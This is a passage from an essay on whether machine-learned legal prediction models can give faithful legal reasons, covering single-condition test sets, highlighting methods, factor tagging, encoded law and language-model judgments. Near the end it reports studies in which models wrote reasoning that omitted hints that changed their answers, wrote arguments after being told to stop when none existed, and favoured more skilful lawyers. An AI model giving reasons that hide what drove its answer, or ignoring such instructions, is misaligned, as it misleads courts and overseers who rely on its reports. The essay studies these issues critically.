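Steging and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. For each condition they want to examine, they build a dedicated test set in which every claimant satisfies all the other conditions and only the facts relevant to that condition vary. The correct answer then depends on that condition alone. Programmers do something similar in unit testing, where they check one component of a program at a time. In the distance set, half the claimants qualify, so a network that ignores distance and accepts everyone scores 50 per cent. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, of their simplest networks over 50 runs:

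| Test set | Trained on 2,400 ordinary cases | Trained on 50,000 ordinary cases | Trained on 50,000 single-failure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Single-failure cases | 72.4 | 81.0 | 98.5 |
| Age only | 52.1 | 60.2 | 98.5 |
| Distance only | 50.1 | 64.4 | 97.2 |

A tester who looked only at the top row could not tell the network that had largely learned the rule from the two that had not. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only modestly, whereas training on single-failure cases nearly solved the problem.

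The method also exposed a gap in a real area of law. Under the Dutch civil code, a person who causes damage must pay for it only if, among other things, the wrongful act is imputable to them through fault, law or common opinion. Steging and colleagues described each case by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them were perfect or nearly perfect. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35 per cent of the possibilities, still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary tests.

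But those networks had largely failed to learn the imputability requirement. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly imposed liability in 87.5 per cent of the cases where only imputability was missing. Their accuracy figures for the same test set, 91 to 94 per cent, imply a lower but still very high error rate, between about half and three quarters of those cases. The cause resembles the one in the welfare experiment. Of the 912 possible cases without liability, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without liability, would contain about four of these, and a network that did not apply the requirement at all would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on an ordinary test.

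Even a condition that rarely changes the result matters to a defendant whose only defence is that the act was not imputable to him. Such defendants may also be more common in practice than in random data. Steging and colleagues treat failure on a single condition as the typical reason for refusing a benefit, and a defendant's lawyer will concentrate on whichever requirement is weakest.

Defenders of learned models have a better answer in the right-hand column of the table, which shows that a network can come close to learning the whole rule. The experiments therefore support the limited premise that high accuracy does not prove a model has learned the law, though it may have. To check, Steging and colleagues needed someone who knew the rule and could write test cases for it, which brings back some of the expert labour that machine learning was meant to avoid. They also used small networks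 and artificial cases, so we cannot infer from their error rates how often a current language model misses a legal condition.

### New rules and old mistakes

Even a model that had learned every rule behind its training cases would have learned only past rules. Bench-Capon argues that a court in a hard case makes a new rule, which should fit earlier decisions but is meant to guide later ones. The rule may depend on a fact that no earlier court considered, or reflect a change in social values. When the US Supreme Court hears a case, much of the argument concerns which rule to adopt, and the majority and minority often defend different rules by appealing to purposes and values. Counting earlier outcomes cannot settle such a disagreement. The new rule succeeds if it survives appeal and later courts endorse it, which requires a justification that persuades lawyers.

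A precedent gets its authority from the standing of the court and the quality of the argument, not from the number of cases. This is why CATO could work with 148 cases, and why researchers could build reasonable theories of the law on capturing wild animals from about half a dozen. But in a training set, an overruled decision counts as much as the one that overruled it unless somebody who knows the law removes it.

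Many past decisions are also wrong. Bench-Capon cites Dutch experiments suggesting that typically more than 20 per cent of decisions under a social assistance act were mistaken, and a 2004 British parliamentary report that put the error rate for Disability Living Allowance at 50 per cent. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat every mistake. An accurate model would also reproduce any prejudice in past decisions, whereas people can read an explicit rule and reject it.

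A defender might argue from these figures that if officials get half the decisions wrong, even a mediocre model could be an improvement. Bench-Capon replies that the authorities treated the error rate as a problem to fix, and that knowingly introducing a system with a high error rate would be unacceptable. That reply does little for a claimant whom the existing system has wronged. Two stronger objections are that a model learning from those decisions has no obvious way to become better than they are, and that a rule-based alternative existed. Bench-Capon notes that a British program for forecasting state pensions, built from explicit rules in the 1980s, greatly reduced errors.

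His paper, written in about 2019, also put the ceiling for machine learning programs that predict cases at around 80 per cent, against more than 90 per cent for systems built by hand. The comparison favoured the hand-built systems, because programs such as IBP started from factors that a person had already assigned, while the program of Aletras and his colleagues started from text. AI models have improved so much since then that nobody should assume the ceiling still holds. But the argument that a decision needs reasons does not depend on low accuracy. The networks in the welfare experiment scored 99 per cent and still missed two conditions, and even a program that predicted every decision correctly would reproduce the mistaken ones.

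Bench-Capon also doubted that the learning algorithms of the time could produce arguments about purpose and value. Language models now write such arguments on request. A model may therefore supply an argument for a new rule, which lawyers would then have to assess on its merits, although a statistical pattern is still not a justification.

### The weight of a bare output

The argument applies less clearly to an opaque model that only advises a judge. If a colleague who is usually right tells her "I would find for the claimant" but won't explain why, she has still learned something. Similarly, a forecast from an accurate model that contradicts her draft is a reason to reread the file. But the forecast doesn't show what she overlooked, and it may be least reliable on the point in dispute. A judge deciding a Dutch case about imputability would learn almost nothing from a network that has ignored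 imputability, even if it is right 98 per cent of the time overall.

A model's output may also depend on which side had the better lawyer. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin tested major AI models as judges and found that the quality of the legal arguments could influence all of them (Scottish Legal News, *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, 2026). A good argument should influence a judge, so this is a fault only when a model favours the more skilful side over the side with the better case. If the model gives no reasons, a judge cannot tell whether that has happened.

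Other legal tasks do not decide anyone's rights. In e-discovery, for example, lawyers in large lawsuits must find the relevant items among many thousands of documents. Bench-Capon accepts machine learning here because a person can check the selected documents against an agreed standard, and an irrelevant one wastes only reading time. This position is reasonable, but the argument is weaker for relevant documents that the system misses, because a party who never sees a decisive memo loses important evidence without knowing it.

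### Courts on AI and reasons in 2026

On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026), the statement bars AI from determining outcomes and from displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it.

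The duty to verify works well for the tasks that the judiciary has been piloting, such as transcription, summaries and chronologies. A judge can compare a chronology with the documents without knowing how the program produced it. To verify a bare prediction that the claimant should win, she would have to work out the case herself, and would then have little need for the prediction.

In *FJL v TGO*, South Africa's High Court in Johannesburg heard an appeal from a judgment whose stated reasons were unreliable. A divorced father had challenged an order keeping his children at their private school while he pursued a further appeal. The acting judge who made the order had cited several cases wrongly, including one, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", that does not exist. Wright (2026) dismissed the appeal for the majority on 31 July, holding that the order was correct and declining to discuss AI.

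Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the reasoning. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but did not find that the acting judge had used it. Citing the Constitutional Court, she described a reasoned judgment as "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". She added that others must be able to find and check the law a court relies on. She then re-examined the order under genuine authorities and upheld it, so the order was justified even though the original reasons for it were defective.

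India's Supreme Court had taken a stricter view on 2 July, in a judgment that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and that courts must set it aside even if the invented material did not affect the outcome.

Opperman also required more than valid reasons. She wrote that a judgment must express the judge's considered view, not "the output of a process that lacks transparency". She would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to conclude that AI had generated the reasoning and that a machine was the true decision-maker. On that view, a model's choice would not become a court's decision even if a clerk wrote impeccable reasons for it. Her remarks do not bind later courts, because the majority did not join them and she did not find that a machine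 had decided anything.

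## Supplying legal reasons for what a learned model outputs

An explanation of a learned model's output can fail because it contains no legal reasons, like the word lists from the program that predicted human rights cases, or because its legal reasons are good but had nothing to do with the output, like the fluent paragraph in the postcode case. Some researchers analyse the model after it has produced an output. Others change what the model learns, use a second program to generate arguments for its output, replace the model with encoded law, or use a language model to write the reasons.

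### Highlighting influential words

A *post-hoc explanation* is generated after the output, by a separate method from the one that produced it. LIME, a popular example, makes many copies of the input with some words deleted, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results, giving each word a weight. SHAP adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each word changes the model's score. Some models also contain *attention weights*, numbers that control how much each part of a text contributes to the next calculation, which a program can display as highlighting.

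Suppose a model gives the tenant in the deposit case a 20 per cent chance of winning if the file contains neither "itemised" nor "March", 40 per cent with "itemised" alone, 30 per cent with "March" alone and 90 per cent with both. "Itemised" adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 40. By the same calculation, "March" gets 30. The credits add up to the 70-point rise, but they don't show that most of it comes from having both words together. Removing "March" would lower the score by 50 points, not the 30 a reader would expect from its credit.

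Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, warns that methods like LIME may raise due process problems because they can mislead users about the basis of a decision. A litigant might respond to the points such a method highlights when the decision rested on others.

Highlighting is also a poor source of legal reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model from 2020, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions, and measured faithfulness with two scores. *Sufficiency* is high if the model stays confident when given only the extracted passages, and *comprehensiveness* is high if it loses confidence when given the text without them. A legal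 expert, who saw only the passages, judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases out of 10 that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not assessed |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 |

MaRC was the more faithful method on both scores, but the expert rejected most of its passages, many of which were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, picked passages by hand from the same ten cases. The first expert found these far more sufficient, although they were shorter in total than MaRC's. The study was small, with only ten cases and one assessor. The faithfulness scores are also uncertain, because ISR ranked above MaRC in a further test that involved retraining the model after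 deleting the extracted words.

The highlighting method could be at fault here, or the model could really be relying on fragments. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, found evidence that the model, again LEGAL-BERT, was at fault. They compared the weight that two explainability methods gave each paragraph with the paragraphs the court had cited in its reasoning, and found correlations close to zero, between 0.003 and 0.094 in size. Removing information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case lowered its performance by at most 0.26 points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes improved it. The model correctly identified only 87 of the 842 instances in which an applicant had claimed a violation and the court had found none.

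If removing a legal concept from a model doesn't make its predictions worse, the model probably wasn't relying on that concept. The method removes only information that a simple linear classifier could recover, however, so some may have survived. A faithful explanation of a model that doesn't rely on legal concepts would not be a legal explanation, whatever highlighting method produced it.

Highlighting might still help a reader as a guide to the file, but the evidence is mixed. *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) tested highlighting from attention weights on 61 people and found no demonstrable improvement in the speed or accuracy of their decisions. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), 206 participants from US law schools received three legal complaints with machine-written summaries. Highlighting made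 no significant difference to how they divided their time between parts of a complaint. An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, on which Nielsen's built, had found that highlighting made legal professionals work faster and trust the summaries more, though greater trust is a doubtful benefit if the highlighted words are the wrong ones.

Several papers from 2026 ask whether such explanations help a person to challenge a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that they offer only weak grounds. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd, and it suggests that the model makes mistakes about people similar to her. But it doesn't show that the model was wrong to refuse her. They propose three better grounds:

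- Equally good models disagree about her.
- The lender holds false information about her, and the correct information would change the result.
- The lender ignored evidence that would have overturned the decision.

In the deposit case, a postmark showing that the landlord's list arrived on the fortieth day would be evidence of the last kind, but the tenant would not know to look for it from a list of word weights.

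Counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the output, have a similar weakness. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that they are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and suggests letting people test a limited number of their own changes to the input. This matters because the EU Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual explanation in CK's case. Łukasz Górski, in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when a company formally complies with a duty of transparency but the customer learns nothing she can use. He would require a justification that connects the facts to the relevant law and contract terms. This would give her legal reasons, but the company could write them without knowing why its model refused her.

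### Tagging factors first

A designer can base predictions on legal concepts instead of explaining a model that ignores them. In Branting's two-stage design, a learned model identifies the legally relevant features in the text, and a second model predicts the outcome from those features alone.

Branting's team built such a system for disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization. A trademark owner who complains about a domain name must show, among other things, that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark. No simple legal rule defines "confusingly similar", so the system checks for more concrete features, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark. It uses a separate learned model for each of 46 such features. An explanation can show an unsuccessful complainant which features her claim lacked and illustrate each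 one with passages from earlier cases.

The method also reduces encoding work, because people tag the findings in only a representative sample of decisions and a program copies the tags to similar sentences in the rest. This works only where decision-makers publish their findings. Branting bases his case for the design on the needs of litigants and adjudicators, and gives no figure for its accuracy. He also notes that almost nobody has studied which explanations help people who represent themselves.

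The second stage can pass both tests because it gives legally meaningful reasons and, if it is simple enough to read, those reasons produce its output. The difficulty is in the first stage. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) point out in *Explaining Factor Ascription* that *factor ascription*, deciding which factors a case contains, also needs an explanation because the parties may disagree about it.

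Their example is *Arco v. Chemcast*, a trade secrets case about a grommet, a ring that lines a hole. In an explanation from factors, the defendant wins because the information had reached outsiders, competitors knew it and others could reverse-engineer it. But Arco had argued that a patent covered its design, which would have added two factors in its favour, that its product was unique and that the defendant's was identical. The court rejected this argument because the patent described a recess that the defendant's grommet did not have. An explanation that starts from the finished list of factors leaves out the recess, which Arco needed to hear about.

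Sometimes the losing side needs to know why a factor is present. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the defendants had signed no confidentiality agreement, yet the court held that they knew the information was confidential. They had learned it as employees, when they owed their employer a duty of fidelity.

Earlier cases can explain why a program ascribes some factors. If a precedent treated an absence of 15 months as a long stay, a program can cite it for an absence of 17 months. It is harder to see how this would work for the shape of a grommet. Mumford and colleagues therefore propose that a learned model should ascribe the factors and that its attention weights should identify the sentences behind each one. This is highlighting again, and the same doubts about faithfulness apply. They reply that a factor is much closer to the facts than a verdict is, so a highlighted sentence may be enough to explain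 it. A lawyer who sees "security measures" beside a sentence about a locked cabinet can at least judge whether the sentence supports the factor. They say the idea needs empirical testing.

Recent systems use language models for the first stage. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for the *actio pauliana*, a remedy in Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors undo certain transactions that harmed them. A language model reads the facts and decides whether each legal criterion holds, and a program written in Catala, a programming language for law, calculates the verdict. The researchers tested three language models on ten cases. In one case, all three models, when given five earlier cases to consult, mistakenly found it unproven that the debtor knew the transaction would harm creditors. The Catala program applied the law correctly to that finding, so it wrongly concluded that the transaction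 stood.

A single wrong tag can therefore produce a complete and well-organised justification for the wrong result. If a verdict requires five criteria, a model that judges each correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 77 per cent of the time. However, a lawyer who knows the file can see which criterion the model got wrong, which a prediction alone would not show.

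### Treating the training cases as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma leave the learned model unchanged and run a second program beside it. This program needs the training cases with their outcomes, the new case and the model's output, but not the model's internal calculations. It cites the training case most similar to the new one among those with the outcome the model gave, and then continues as in the Bribed dialogue.

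The result reads like a legal argument if the features of the cases are legal factors, but it is much harder to call it an explanation of the model. In Bribed, the method could justify a win for either side. If a programming error changed the model's output from "plaintiff" to "defendant", the explainer would cite NoMeasures instead of Deceived. If the postcode program rejected a tenant, an explainer that compared cases only by legal factors would cite an earlier tenant who lost on similar facts. Adding the postcode to the features would let the explainer mention it but would not show that the model had used it.

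The explainer selects training cases because they resemble the new one, but the most similar case may have had little effect on the output. Citing it is still arguably better than citing a case the model never encountered, since the training cases did shape the model. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), whose work Staliūnaitė and colleagues mention, use influence functions to estimate how much the output would change if a particular training case had counted for less. An explainer could cite the most influential cases, but they might not make a good legal argument.

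The better defence is that a legal decision needs a justification, however it was reached. Mumford and colleagues also take this view of legal explanations. On this view, Prakken and Ratsma's program does the right job, but it has the same weakness as the clerk who writes reasons for whatever a model outputs.

The dialogue is more useful as a check. A judge has good reason to reject the output, whatever caused it, if every defence of it depends on a substitution she finds implausible, such as treating ease of reverse engineering as equivalent to availability elsewhere.

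### Replacing the model with encoded law

A designer can avoid the problem of faithfulness by using explicit rules to make the decision. In *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020) did this for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They used an *abstract dialectical framework* (ADF), a tree of statements, each with a condition for accepting it based on the statements below it.

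The tree has 51 statements. The top statement is the verdict, that there was a violation. Five issues come below it: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the case is admissible, whether the hearing was fair and public, whether the court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of a defendant. Ten abstract factors come next, followed by 35 base-level factors, each of which is a question for the user. A Prolog program works through the tree and prints a line for every statement it settles.

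In *Moser v. Austria*, for example, the program reported that the national court had neither held its hearing nor pronounced its decision in public, and that the two sides had not been on equal terms. It used these same legal reasons to conclude that the case was not fair and public, and that Austria had violated Article 6.

The legal reasons are only as good as the answers and conditions that people supply. The output for *Moser* includes the line "Was informed in the correct language". The case facts did not discuss language, so the researchers assumed that there had been no problem. A reader of the output cannot distinguish this assumption from a finding.

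The conditions can be wrong too. Under the paper's table of conditions, answering yes to "Was the person bringing the case the victim?" leads to rejecting the statement that the applicant is a victim. The program code has this condition the right way round, so the error is probably just a slip in the table. A careful reader can spot it quickly, whereas an equivalent mistake inside a neural network would be far harder to find.

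The program matched the court in all ten test cases, and Collenette and colleagues compare this with the 79 per cent accuracy of Aletras and colleagues' program. The comparison is weak because a program with a true accuracy of 79 per cent would get ten out of ten random cases right about 9 per cent of the time, and the researchers chose these cases to exercise different parts of the tree. As with IBP, people also entered the factors by hand. A later, larger project is better evidence. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) reports that the extended tool matched 97 per cent of the court's decisions on the first pass, and describes the usability results of its user studies as "highly encouraging". Usability is separate from reliability, since a tool can be easy to use without helping a lawyer notice a wrong answer.

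Encoded law may also be easier to keep accurate as the law changes. Collenette and colleagues cite an experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, in which a learned model was about 80 per cent accurate on Article 6 when its training and test cases came from the same years. Accuracy was 64 per cent when the model was trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 and 2015, and 59 per cent when it was trained only on cases from before 2005 and tested on cases from 2016 and 2017. When a landmark judgment changes the law, an expert can edit the relevant condition in the tree, whereas a learned model needs a revised training set.

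The main objection is again the work of encoding, because a lawyer has to answer the tree's questions for every new case. Collenette and colleagues accept this and suggest using machine learning to answer the questions. *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) takes up that suggestion. The combination saves labour, but it makes the ADF the second stage of a two-stage system, and somebody again has to explain the factors.

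### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can read the facts, choose a winner and write a judgment in one step, without a list of factors or a tree. Its reasons look like legal reasons but may be bad ones, as with the invented precedent in *FJL v TGO*. A court can find such faults by checking the reasons.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested eight language models on three-ply arguments, giving each model a new case and two precedents as lists of factors. The models avoided inventing factors more than 90 per cent of the time but often left out relevant ones. In another test, the cases had no factors in common, and the models were instructed to stop if they could not make an argument. Most wrote one anyway. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the rates are probably out of date. The last test remains important because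 a court needs to know when a position has no support, and a program that can always produce an argument hides the lack of support.

"Faithfulness" in that paper's title means that an argument sticks to the facts the model received, not that it reports what drove the model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested the latter by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions were not legal. The legal equivalent would be a model that favours the party with the more skilful lawyer, as the models in the Irish persuasion study sometimes did, and then writes a judgment that justifies its decision on the merits.

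A language model produces each word from the words before it, so reasons written before the verdict can affect the verdict. This makes them potentially more faithful than reasons written afterwards, but they may omit other parts of the input that also affected the verdict. Researchers cannot yet settle the matter by looking inside the model. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve.

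Checking with a second language model doesn't solve this either. Namazov and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to judge the same extracted passages as their legal expert. The best agreement with the expert was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. A newer model might match the expert much better, but it would still be judging whether the reasons look adequate, and unfaithful reasons can look adequate.

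Changing the input is a more direct test. A tester could run the deposit case twice, changing only the tenant's postcode. If the verdict changes while the written reasons discuss only the burns and the date, the reasons are unfaithful. If the verdict stays the same, the postcode did not decide that case, and the tester can next vary the tenant's name, the order of the arguments and the quality of her lawyer's prose.
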